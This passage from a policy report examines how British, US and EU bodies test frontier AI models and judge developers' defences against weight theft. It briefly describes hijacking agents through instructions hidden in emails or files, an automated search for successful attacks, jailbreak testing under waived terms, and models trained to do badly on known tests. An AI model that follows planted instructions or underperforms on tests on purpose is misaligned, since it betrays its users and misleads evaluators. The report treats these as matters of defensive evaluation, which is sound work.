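*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) explains that the institute relies on developers' goodwill for access to their models because it cannot compel them to provide it. An expert borrowed from the NCSC might know exactly which system to examine, but the developer could still refuse access.

Another government can also cut off the institute's access to models. Muncaster reported that the Trump administration for a time blocked testing bodies outside the United States from frontier models. While the block lasted, the institute's skills were of little use for judging the newest American models. By October 2026 the institute had resumed testing, including of Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

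Members of Parliament have identified the same problem. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published on November 18, 2026, lists the lack of statutory powers for model access and the lack of independent verification of developers' safety claims as separate gaps in British regulation. The distinction matters for security assessments because a law could give the institute access to a model without letting it inspect the building where the developer keeps the weights.

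On October 12, Narayan announced amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would deal with serious AI incidents, including how companies identify and report them. The government then tabled a new clause that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). Inspections could cover the companies' security as well as their models. Smith describes this as a power for the government, so it is unclear whether the institute would use it or advise whoever did.

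The bill had not become law by the end of November. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), published on November 30, the government promised to pass it and summarised its rules for essential services, data centres and IT providers. The summary did not mention inspections of AI developers. The announcement also offered developers the institute's help with independent evaluation, which they can decline.

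Burnham told MPs that day that independent experts, "potentially embedded within the AI labs", should be able to check whether developers manage their risks. Unlike testers who only send requests to a model, experts inside a company could see how it stores its weights and who has access to them. Burnham did not say who would employ the experts, whether the NCSC would supply any, or whether their job would cover protection against theft.

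## The US interagency task force on testing AI models

The United States has a standing group, the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) task force, whereas Britain's NCSC and AI Security Institute work together project by project. NIST announced the task force on November 20, 2024, about a year and a half before the government said in May 2026 that it would test new models before their release. The chair is the NIST centre now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). CAISSI has the agreements with AI developers, while several of the members have secret knowledge about weapons and foreign hackers.

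### Members and what they contribute

NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the first members:

- The Department of Defense, including the NSA and the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office.
- The Department of Homeland Security, including CISA.
- The Department of Energy and ten of its national laboratories.
- The National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency.

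The Department of Energy's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024) names the ten laboratories, including Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, which work on the country's nuclear weapons. Cyber security is one of many subjects the taskforce studies. It also studies whether AI models could help with nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological weapons, and what the models mean for critical infrastructure and conventional warfare.

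Each member of the task force lends expertise, technical infrastructure and other resources. Together they are meant to develop new tests, assess national security risks and attack models to find weaknesses. The infrastructure may matter as much as the expertise, because a weapons laboratory already has buildings and computers where staff can work with nuclear secrets, and a civilian standards institute would need years to build its own.

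Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) is unusual in having publicly named its representatives. The NSA and CISA have made no comparable announcement. PNNL chose Jessica Baweja, an applied research psychologist, and Nathan Hodas, who leads the laboratory's investment in generative AI (PNNL, 2024). Nothing in the announcement suggests that either of them left their job to work at NIST. Baweja expected the group to evaluate models before deployment and find out whether people could use them for harm, which is a capability test.

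The size of the group is also uncertain. In May 2026 NIST added a note to its original announcement saying that TRAINS had participants from more than ten agencies, but didn't name the new ones. Slides that NIST (2026) presented on March 27 still showed only the founding members. Several agencies may have joined within a few weeks, or NIST may have counted the parts of a department separately in the later figure.

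The public record doesn't show how many people each member sends, how much time they spend on the task force, or who pays them. It also doesn't show how the group settles disagreements or which models the NSA and CISA helped test. The members may well pay for their own people under GAO's exception for related work, because an NSA employee who studies AI hacking for the task force is arguably still doing the NSA's job.

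### The agreements with developers

CAISI made its first agreements in August 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI, and later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

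According to the March slides, such an agreement gives the centre privileged access to models before and after release. It also lets the centre share its results confidentially, so that the developer can improve its safeguards and the testers can improve their methods.

The developer also waives its terms of service, which normally forbid users to "jailbreak" a model, or trick it into breaking its rules. The waiver lets the centre do this and probe the model for security issues. Developers often also supply a version with some or all of the safeguards removed, so that testers can measure what the model is able to do when it doesn't refuse.

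All the evaluations that NIST lists are of models, although "security issues" could in principle include weaknesses in the developer's own network. The evaluations measure general skills such as programming and mathematics, dangerous abilities in hacking, chemistry and biology, the performance of Chinese models, and how well AI agents resist attack.

The work on agents comes closest to ordinary cyber security. An attacker can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in an email or file that the agent will read. To study this, the centre built a replica of Google's office software and filled it with thousands of realistic files written by AI. It also built a system that searches for successful attacks by repeatedly selecting the better ones and varying them. Standard tests often overstate how robust models are, because real attackers adapt.

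### Combining access with secret knowledge

If a developer gives CAISI an unreleased model that is very good at hacking, the centre's staff can count how many known software flaws it finds. They will struggle to judge whether a technique it devises would be new to a foreign intelligence service or has been in use for years. An NSA specialist might know, but couldn't enter classified examples into a model running on a company's unclassified servers.

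The May 2026 agreements offer a way round this by supporting testing in classified environments, which are facilities and computers approved for secret information. If the model runs there, the NSA can test it with material the developer's staff are not allowed to see. NIST says that evaluators from across government may take part in the tests and regularly give feedback through TRAINS. It has not said how often evaluators have used a classified environment, or which agencies' facilities they used.

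The centre tells the developer in confidence what it found in testing, and the task force passes findings to other national security agencies for use in their own work. In return for their expertise, the lending agencies learn early what a new model can do.

If the NSA's specialist judges a model dangerous based on secret information, CAISI, which chairs the task force, may have to give the developer a vague warning that CAISI's own staff cannot check.

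The members also depend on the chair, CAISI, because developers deal with CAISI under these agreements. Since June 2026, an executive order has given the NSA another route to unreleased models. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, objects that the order lets the NSA's director both set the standard for covered frontier models and decide which models meet it.

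The same division of labour could support a security assessment. CAISI would negotiate access to a developer's network diagrams, logs and buildings, and the NSA would supply people who know how a state would attack the developer. But the published terms don't mention that kind of access, and there is no public sign that TRAINS has tried such an assessment.

### Standards for high-security AI data centres

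America's AI Action Plan, a White House policy document from July 2025, separately called for new technical standards for high-security AI data centres, which bear more directly on whether a developer could protect its model weights from theft. It assigned the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and NIST, including the centre, to lead this work with industry. Several of these bodies also belong to TRAINS, but the plan does not assign the work to the task force.

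NIST set out its approach in the March slides:

- Hold a workshop and listening sessions with AI companies, think tanks and others.
- Find out where existing data centre standards fall short for AI.
- Draft a baseline standard, with add-ons for sites that need more security.
- Publish an "overlay", which adapts NIST's existing catalogue of security measures to AI data centres.

NIST can start from its guidance on supercomputers, which are similar in design to AI data centres. It also wants to weigh security against slower construction, inconvenience for staff and harder equipment upgrades. These drawbacks matter to developers, who are building data centres as fast as they can.

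In late March 2026, eight months after the Action Plan, NIST still described all of these steps as plans. Progress since then is unclear.

A standard of this kind can give people without clearance the benefit of secret knowledge. If an intelligence agency has seen foreign hackers enter a building's network through the cooling system, it can press for a rule about cooling systems without explaining why. Any official could then check a data centre against the rule. But the agencies may leave out a measure if publishing it would reveal too much about what they know. NIST's outline also doesn't assign anyone to check whether a particular developer follows the standard, and it doesn't specify which attackers the baseline or the add-ons should stop.

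### The chair in 2026

The centre signed more agreements with developers but lost much of its standing. In April the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days in the job. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, where Burns had worked as a researcher.

Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, took over and left in July. In *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, Bennet (2026) reported that Fall had resigned and that a Commerce official said everyone had understood the appointment to be temporary. But in an August letter to the commerce secretary, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, cited press reports that the White House had ousted both directors (Khanna, 2026). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, also became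 acting head of the centre. Commerce officials expected to name a permanent director within weeks but had not done so by early November.

The centre's work also became less visible to the public. In May the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, the part of its website that described the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Transformer. Hsiao (2026), citing *The Wall Street Journal* in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, writes that the administration told the centre in June to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, who advises the president on cyber security, was one of the officials who gave the instruction. The centre was still expected to test models and work with other agencies, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing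 Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which draws on the same newspaper. Some officials thought the June executive order assigned work the centre already did to a new group.

Members of both parties objected. On June 30 Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to let the centre publish again where possible. Senator Budd's office (2026) argued that the centre's research helps American developers. In his August letter, Khanna also complained that the centre no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026).

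The halt was apparently not total. Khanna quoted a preliminary evaluation of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, by the centre and the UK AI Security Institute. It found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyber attacks. In October the data company Scale published a chemistry test for AI models made through its partnership with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

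For outsiders trying to judge the task force, the missing reports matter more than the changes of director, because a published evaluation might show which agencies took part and how much their knowledge changed the result. Outsiders have few other ways to get this information. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that Cairncross's office declined to hand over key documents on the government's voluntary testing framework, even though a nonprofit had sued for them and reached an agreement in September.

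### Reporting to the White House

On October 12, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report by The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to White House decision-making on AI. A senior Commerce official said that the commerce secretary had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage the centre. If so, the move would formalise influence they already had.

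The Associated Press reported in November that, according to two former officials, people at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). According to the article, critics worry that political appointees could alter or suppress findings to please the AI industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money.

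There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a test result. The publishing halt does support the critics' case, since Cairncross helped to impose it and is one of the two officials to whom the centre's leaders would report. But a chair backed by the White House might more easily get time and staff from the NSA, which is far larger and belongs to another department.

Borrowing more experts from the NSA and CISA would do little to address concerns about independence, because both agencies also answer to the president. Their staff could improve a finding's technical quality, but would not make it any safer from political pressure.

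### H.R. 9363, the bill to put the centre into law

Congress has never passed a law establishing the centre, which makes it easy for an administration to rename, redirect or bypass it. H.R. 9363, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), would establish it in law. The bill's main sponsor, California Republican Jay Obernolte, introduced it on June 18, 2026, and it has supporters in both parties. The House science committee approved it a week later by 29 votes to 0.

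The House Science Committee adopted a replacement text, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), which would establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" within NIST. Several of its provisions concern help from other agencies.

The director would have to consult members of the intelligence community and the secretaries of energy, defense and homeland security. The NSA is part of the defense department, and CISA is part of homeland security. But the bill would not oblige any agency to answer the centre's questions, share secrets or send staff. It also doesn't mention TRAINS, so the task force would continue only as long as its members wanted it to.

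Each year the commerce secretary would have to report to Congress on these consultations and on gaps in the centre's workforce. The report would include any recommendations for filling those gaps, such as "temporary rotational assignments" from other agencies. The bill doesn't require the secretary to say how many people the NSA has lent. The centre could also exchange staff with similar institutes abroad, such as Britain's, but not with those of foreign adversaries.

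Some of the new duties go beyond testing capabilities. The director would evaluate and improve security measures against threats including tampering with models, data leaks, attacks through suppliers and "model extraction". The bill doesn't define "model extraction", which specialists often use to mean copying a model by querying it many times, so the term may not cover the theft of weights from a server. The centre would also help NIST develop standards for data centre security and assess whether developers were adopting them. That assessment could come close to what an official needs when a developer claims that its weights are safe.

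The centre would still need voluntary agreements with American companies to evaluate their models, and the bill gives its director no power to make or enforce rules. The bill also restricts what governments may do with the information that developers supply.

The bill would do little to reverse the setbacks of 2026. The director "may" publish evaluations but doesn't have to, so an administration could legally keep them private. The commerce secretary would have to appoint a director within three months, but the bill sets no fixed term and does not protect the director from dismissal. It would give the centre the right to take part in any discussions between agencies on AI policy and to send recommendations directly to the National Security Council. Congress could at least follow this formal link to the White House more easily than an informal request to report to a White House office.

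The committee postponed deciding the centre's size. The bill allows up to 15 specially paid technical experts. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), Obernolte proposed removing that limit and raising the centre's funding, then withdrew both amendments because nobody yet knew the right numbers. If the limit stays, the centre will have more reason to borrow staff. The House Science Committee also records that three additions were adopted by voice vote, on standards for AI agents, research into how models reach their answers, and trends in AI systems that do AI research by themselves.

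Obernolte is also drafting a much broader bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Cybersecurity Dive reports that this bill would also establish the centre in law and have it certify private auditors, who would check whether large developers had met new transparency requirements. CAISI would then need enough expertise to judge the auditors, even if it never inspected a developer itself.

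H.R. 9363 has no final text yet. In mid-November, the American Institute of Physics' bill tracker, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), still listed the June committee vote as the latest action. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

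## The NSA as judge of frontier models in the United States

CAISI can draw on the NSA's experts through the TRAINS task force and still issue its own findings. But under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, the NSA's director decides which AI models are so good at hacking that they need special handling, and NIST, CAISI's parent agency, only advises.

The order followed Anthropic's April announcement of Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. An earlier outline suggested giving the government 90 days with such a model before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The White House postponed the signing for about two weeks after companies complained of overregulation, and the final text allows 30 days.

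### Section 3 of the order, step by step

Section 3 of the order gave officials 60 days to set up secret tests and a framework for voluntary cooperation with developers. It divides the work as follows:

| Task | Who does it | Whom they consult |
|---|---|---|
| Build the classified tests | Treasury, the NSA and CISA | The White House chief of staff (through the national cyber director), the president's science adviser and NIST |
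| Designate covered frontier models | The NSA's director | The national cyber director, the science adviser, CISA's director and other defense officials |
| Design the voluntary framework | Treasury, the NSA and CISA, with developers | The same officials as for the tests |
| Choose trusted partners | The developer and the federal government | Nobody named |

The tests measure "advanced cyber capabilities", meaning how well a model can hack. A model that exceeds a threshold becomes a covered frontier model. Officials may share the results with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but a developer has no right to see the tests.

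The order's wording on designation is slightly ambiguous. It directs the three agencies to determine the threshold, then adds that the NSA's director makes "such a determination". Read literally, this means the director sets the threshold, but it leaves open who applies it to each model. Commentators generally think the director also decides whether individual models meet it.

Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The 30 days therefore come before the first limited release, which may be well before the public launch.

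Trusted partners are organisations that get early access to strengthen their defences before attackers have a comparable tool. The order mentions critical infrastructure as a purpose but sets no criteria for choosing partners. A separate provision directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

Under the last paragraph of section 3, nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or approval for new models, so a developer can decline to take part and release its model anyway. But the paragraph limits only section 3, so it does not stop the government from using other laws against a model.

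### NIST as the adviser

The NSA's director signs the result, whereas CAISI would sign it in an ordinary secondment. The order does not mention CAISI. NIST can comment on the tests and the framework, but the director does not have to consult it about a designation.

This surprised some observers, because CAISI already had agreements with the leading developers and a mandate to test models for national security risks. *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, which places technical experts in federal offices, reports that OpenAI and others wanted a civilian agency to run the evaluations. It also reports that the NSA's AI centre works with CAISI on evaluations, so the civilian staff may have more influence in practice than the order gives them.

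The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) points out that when an intelligence agency does the judging, developers may not know in advance whether a model will pass the threshold, and the public cannot comment on the criteria as it normally can when the government sets standards. Companies based outside the United States may also hesitate to submit a model to another country's intelligence agency.

Representative Lori Trahan has a more fundamental objection. She argues that oversight belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned" (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). She co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would put oversight of frontier AI under civilian leadership.

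### Hacking ability, not the developer's defences

The NSA's tests measure a model's capabilities, so they do not measure whether the developer could protect the model from theft. Section 3 does not direct anyone to inspect a developer's network, question its security staff or try to steal the model's weights.

Section 3 mentions security in one place, where it makes the government's access subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider risk (the danger that someone with legitimate access misuses it). These requirements cover how the model is handled during the review. They matter because any copy the government receives is another copy that could be stolen.

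Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on August 4, reports that the model would stay in a high-security environment during the 30 days, with detailed logs of who uses it and limits on employees' access. Nolan thinks the limits would apply to the developer's own staff. If so, the developer would have to show that it can secure a model for a few weeks, and the reviewers might learn something about the developer's security. But someone could also steal the model in the months before the review, or afterwards, when the developer is running copies for customers.

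The months before the review are a particular gap because developers use their best models internally before releasing them. Axios reports that officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to launch as possible. The America First Policy Institute (2026) therefore proposes that developers disclose any system that reaches the frontier by the government's classified measure, whatever its stage of development. Officials would then at least know that a model worth stealing exists, though they would still need someone to check how well the company guards it.

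A companion directive on AI in national security, NSPM-11, comes closer to that task. It tells the NSA's AI centre to partner with willing companies to secure frontier technology. Horizon's guide suggests this could include joint attack exercises, help vetting employees and stronger protection for data centres. Such an exercise could produce better evidence about a developer's defences than any test under the order. But the developer can decline, and the guide mentions no duty to give CAISI the results. The directive does not mention the Commerce Department, which oversees NIST.

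### What officials had carried out by December 2026

CISA received full access to Mythos Preview only around June 10, two months after Anthropic announced the model, and still lacked clear guidance from the White House a week later, according to *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026). By then CISA had less than eight weeks left to help build tests for such models. It had also lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director, Horizon notes.

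The government restricted two developers' models before the framework existed. On June 12 the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, ending public access to them. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and in July the administration approved a wider release. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, argues that such steps make the framework voluntary "in name only".

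OpenAI's launch supports that argument, since a developer that has just seen a competitor lose its market will find a request hard to refuse. However, the think tank acknowledges that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. The pressure also came from export law and the Commerce Department, and there is no known designation by the NSA. The administration later lifted the restrictions on Anthropic.

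A White House official said on August 3 that the framework was complete by the deadline but would not say what it contained, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, officials showed it to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. Nolan reports that the companies agreed to the arrangement, but that the White House did not plan to publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (September 9, 2026) reports that those present could not photograph the document, so the industry has had to rely largely on memory.

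People briefed on the framework told Axios that it covers closed models, whose weights the developer doesn't release, if they have state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but that it doesn't clearly define either term. The order itself uses a narrower criterion, a threshold on a hacking test, and it is unclear how the two fit together. Reviewers would come from various parts of the administration, so the NSA's director may control the designation but not the whole review.

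The framework leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Protecting weights from theft makes no sense if the developer plans to publish them, but an open-weight model's hacking ability matters at least as much as a closed model's, because nobody can recall the model after release. Several of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and their developers have little reason to volunteer for an American review. The lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for them. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told companies they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models.

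Later in August, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said at an industry event that the agency wanted "access to all the models" and was having many conversations with frontier developers. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* adds that he did not name the companies or say whether any had provided an unreleased model. He may also have meant access for ordinary use, since the NSA wants commercial models for its own work. His remarks therefore show that the agency was seeking access, but not that the reviews had begun.

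By September the people briefed on the framework still could not say how a developer should approach the government, who would review its model or what counted as a covered model. One of them told Axios that the definition amounted to the government trusting companies to recognize when they were making a new frontier model. The framework also had no process for reporting incidents to the public. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The answer matters to the UK AI Security Institute, whose access the Trump administration had already blocked once.

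On October 4 Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as his "AI czar". Clayton also leads the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House group that will coordinate the government's dealings with AI (Duster, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*). The group has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). If the period began with the announcement, the report is due in early February 2027.

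The executive order gives the director of national intelligence no role in designating models. But Clayton oversees the intelligence community, which includes the NSA, so the official who judges the models and the one who coordinates AI policy now both come from that community. As of early December, neither the NSA nor any developer appears to have publicly named a covered frontier model.

### The case for the NSA

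Few other agencies could do the technical work as well. The NSA has one of the government's largest groups of skilled hackers, and its director also commands US Cyber Command, which conducts military operations in cyberspace. NSA staff already have security clearances and facilities for handling classified information. They can compare a model's attacks with classified intelligence on foreign operations.

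Keeping the tests secret also has a technical advantage. If developers knew the exact tasks, they could train a model to do badly on them, or the answers might end up in a model's training data. Foreign hackers could also learn from published tasks which techniques the NSA considers advanced.

The NSA can also start a review immediately. If CAISI waited for a new model before asking to borrow an NSA specialist, the Defense Department's normal notice period would last longer than the whole review. The TRAINS task force weakens this argument because its members have already agreed to work together. If enough NSA staff served on it, CAISI could use their knowledge just as quickly and still sign the finding itself.

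The NSA's advantages are therefore greater for running the tests than for decisions that also involve commercial and political judgement, such as which companies get early access to a model. Expertise in foreign hacking doesn't help much in deciding whether it is fair for one bank to receive a powerful security tool a month before its competitors.

### A proposal for outside assessors

Mingyan (Iris) Liu argues in an October memo for the Federation of American Scientists that the NSA's director should not both help set the standard and apply it without an outside check. If the director designates a model that is less capable than it seems, the developer faces delays and the government wastes effort on it. If the director fails to designate a dangerous model, it may reach the public without the safeguards it needs.

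Liu also argues that secrecy makes the voluntary scheme less attractive to developers, who can't examine the tests or check whether the NSA treats their competitors the same way. They may decide that a good relationship with the government isn't worth the trouble of taking part, and the government would then lose access to the models that worry it most.

The proposed assessors are federally funded research and development centres, which universities or nonprofits usually run for the government. Liu suggests four, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They do classified work already, and their contracts restrict outside business, so AI developers do not fund them. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026), which reprints the memo, sets out five steps:

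1. The agencies named in the order develop the classified tests.
2. A developer volunteers a model, and the Defense Department assigns it to one of the centres.
3. The centre tests the model in an isolated environment and keeps full logs.
4. It reports for each standard whether the model exceeds the threshold, does not exceed it or remains undetermined.
5. The NSA's director reads the report and decides.

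This arrangement is modelled on FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services. Independent assessors examine a service's security, but a federal official decides whether to accept the risk. Liu suggests budgeting $30–75 million for the first year and $20–50 million a year after that, or starting with a smaller one-year pilot.

The centres would be independent of AI developers but much less independent of the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, the sponsor of all four. The director would also keep both powers that Liu objects to. The main benefit would be that the centres put their findings in writing, so if the director overruled one, officials with clearance could see that and ask why, although the public could not.

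The plan would not fill the gap in security assessments either, since the centres would test models and their safeguards. But at least one centre, the Software Engineering Institute, has relevant experience. It helped the Defense Department develop its cyber security certification for defence contractors, which concerns how well companies protect themselves. A government could draw on that work to assess AI developers' defences.

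Liu also proposes that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, after taking public comment and consulting the NSA and CISA. She cites CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a partnership with industry that began in 2021 with mostly large technology and security companies and never published clear criteria for joining. CISA's own advisory committee told it to explain the criteria better. Liu's proposal would restore something like the ordinary relationship, in which the civilian body writes the rules and the cyber agencies advise.

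### Senator Warner's AI Risk Board

In July 2026, Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, introduced a bill that would change the division of power further. The *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (Warner, 2026) would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board inside NIST. The NSA, CISA, NIST, the Treasury and the commerce secretary would each choose at least one member. The commerce secretary would add outside experts, including some from AI companies and some with no ties to them.

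The board would decide by majority vote how to determine which capabilities pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. This standard would cover more than hacking. The NSA would help set it but could not veto it. The NSA's exact influence is uncertain because the bill doesn't fix how many members each official may appoint.

Members would need top secret clearance and would lose their seats if they couldn't get it. The director of national intelligence would have to give the board relevant threat information, in secret briefings where necessary. The outside experts could then argue with the NSA's members about the same evidence, which they can't do under the executive order. People from AI companies would have to disclose their interests and stay out of votes that would directly and materially benefit their employers.

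The NSA would continue to test frontier models, and developers could no longer refuse to take part. At least 21 days before putting a frontier model on the market, a company would have to give the NSA's AI centre access to it, including the weights and the software needed to run it. NIST would keep a public registry of frontier models, with a procedure for companies to dispute whether their models belong on it. If NIST's director found that a company had not given the NSA the required access, the attorney general could seek a fine of at least $100,000 a day, after giving the company a week to withdraw the model and provide access.

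The bill would separate the roles that Liu wants to separate. A board would write the standard, the NSA would test, and NIST would identify violations. But a bad test result would not stop a release. The NSA would send the developer security guidance, which the developer could ignore, so the bill would compel developers to provide access to their models without requiring a licence to release them. It would also give the NSA a complete copy of every frontier model, which would make the agency a more attractive target for the foreign intelligence services it is supposed to help keep out.

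The bill goes further than the order on developers' defences, though mainly through advice. The board would recommend cyber security measures and develop ways for companies to measure the risk from their own employees. For at least three years, the NSA would also run a pilot programme to share secret threat information, which could include signs that foreign hackers had entered a company's network, with companies that supply AI to the federal government. Under the bill, taking part would not be a certification or endorsement, so a company could not present it as proof of good security.

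## Technical support for the EU AI Office from ENISA, ANSSI and BSI

Unlike the British and American institutes, the EU AI Office can enforce a legal duty on developers to protect their models from theft. But it has no counterpart to the GCHQ officials who work with the UK institute or the NSA staff on the TRAINS task force. ENISA has no intelligence officers, and the agencies with direct experience of state hackers, such as ANSSI and BSI, answer to national governments. The AI Office can therefore demand a developer's security documents but has more trouble finding people to assess them.

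### The duty and the powers behind it

Article 55(1)(d) of the AI Act requires developers to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for any general-purpose model with systemic risk and for its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and the Commission can designate others. The duty took effect on August 2, 2025, but for models put on the market before that date, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

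The Act doesn't define "adequate" or specify which attackers developers must defend against. One of its recitals, which explain the law without adding duties, mentions accidental leaks, unauthorised access and model theft, and suggests securing weights, algorithms, servers and data. An official still can't tell from the Act whether a developer must be able to keep out a foreign intelligence service.

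The Commission could not enforce the duty until August 2, 2026. The EU amended the Act that year through the "AI Omnibus", which postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and, for those built into regulated products, to August 2028. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) confirms that enforcement against developers of general-purpose models went ahead on the original date. In a report for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, lists four articles that the AI Office can now use:

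- Article 91 lets it demand documents and information.
- Article 92 lets it evaluate a model if the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access to the model, including its source code.
- Article 93 lets it require corrective measures and, if necessary, restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal.
- Article 101 lets it impose fines. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*; the higher figure applies.

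Article 92 also allows the Commission to appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation on its behalf. They must be independent of AI providers, but the Act does not exclude government employees, so in principle the Commission could appoint a specialist from ANSSI or BSI.

However, the article fits capability tests better than security assessments. It covers access to the model but does not mention entering a data centre, interviewing security staff or attacking the developer's network. To see network diagrams and access logs, the AI Office would probably have to request them under Article 91 and judge the developer's defences from documents.

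The AI Office's conclusions must also withstand a challenge. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must show the developer its preliminary findings and hear the reply, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine. An expert who reports only that the defences "look weak" would be of limited use, because the AI Office needs reasons that its lawyers can explain and the developer can contest.

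### What the Code of Practice asks, and against whom

The Safety and Security chapter of the 2025 *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI) turns the one-line duty into specific commitments. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the Act. A developer that doesn't sign must still meet the duty, but can show that it does in another way.

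Under Commitment 6, a developer sets a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers its measures should stop. The goal must cover non-state outsiders, insiders and "other expected threat actors", and must take account of the model's current and likely future capabilities.

The code does not list states among the attackers that developers must guard against. A developer has to plan for a state-level attacker only if it expects one or the AI Office persuades it to expect one. A developer that planned only for criminals and insiders would be aiming for roughly level 3 on RAND's scale, one level below what would keep out most state operations.

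The wording leaves the AI Office much to dispute. An official assessing Google's "level 2+", for example, would have to judge whether that level stops insiders and organised criminals, as the code requires, and whether Google can reasonably leave out states that it accepts might want the model. Someone who has worked against state hackers could help with both questions.

An appendix lists the protective measures. According to ASIS, an association of security professionals, the code covers physical security and insider risks as well as computer networks. For the weights, developers must keep a register of the devices that hold copies, control copying, protect stored copies and restrict physical access. A developer may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same purpose, and may phase the measures in as the model becomes more capable. Both options are sensible, but they make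 it harder to check compliance with a checklist.

The code also exempts a model from its security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. The reasoning is that a thief would gain little by stealing a model worse than one available for free. But in the UK AI Security Institute's comparison, open models were only about half a year behind closed ones at hacking. If the gap is similar for other abilities, the commitment may stop covering a frontier model little more than half a year after its release. The legal duty in Article 55 would still apply, but with less guidance on how to meet it.

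### The report that reaches the AI Office

A developer that signs the code must send the AI Office a "Model Report" by the time it puts a model on the market. The developer can take up to 15 more business days if it submits an interim version and the AI Office considers that it is acting in good faith. The report must give the security goal, describe every security measure and explain how the measures meet the goal. It must also explain how far the measures follow standards or guidance (the code gives RAND's report as an example).

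The developer must attach any available independent external security reviews, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. These reviews may be the most useful part of the file, because a specialist could use them to see, without visiting the developer, how long the reviewers had, which systems they could attack and which routes they never tried.

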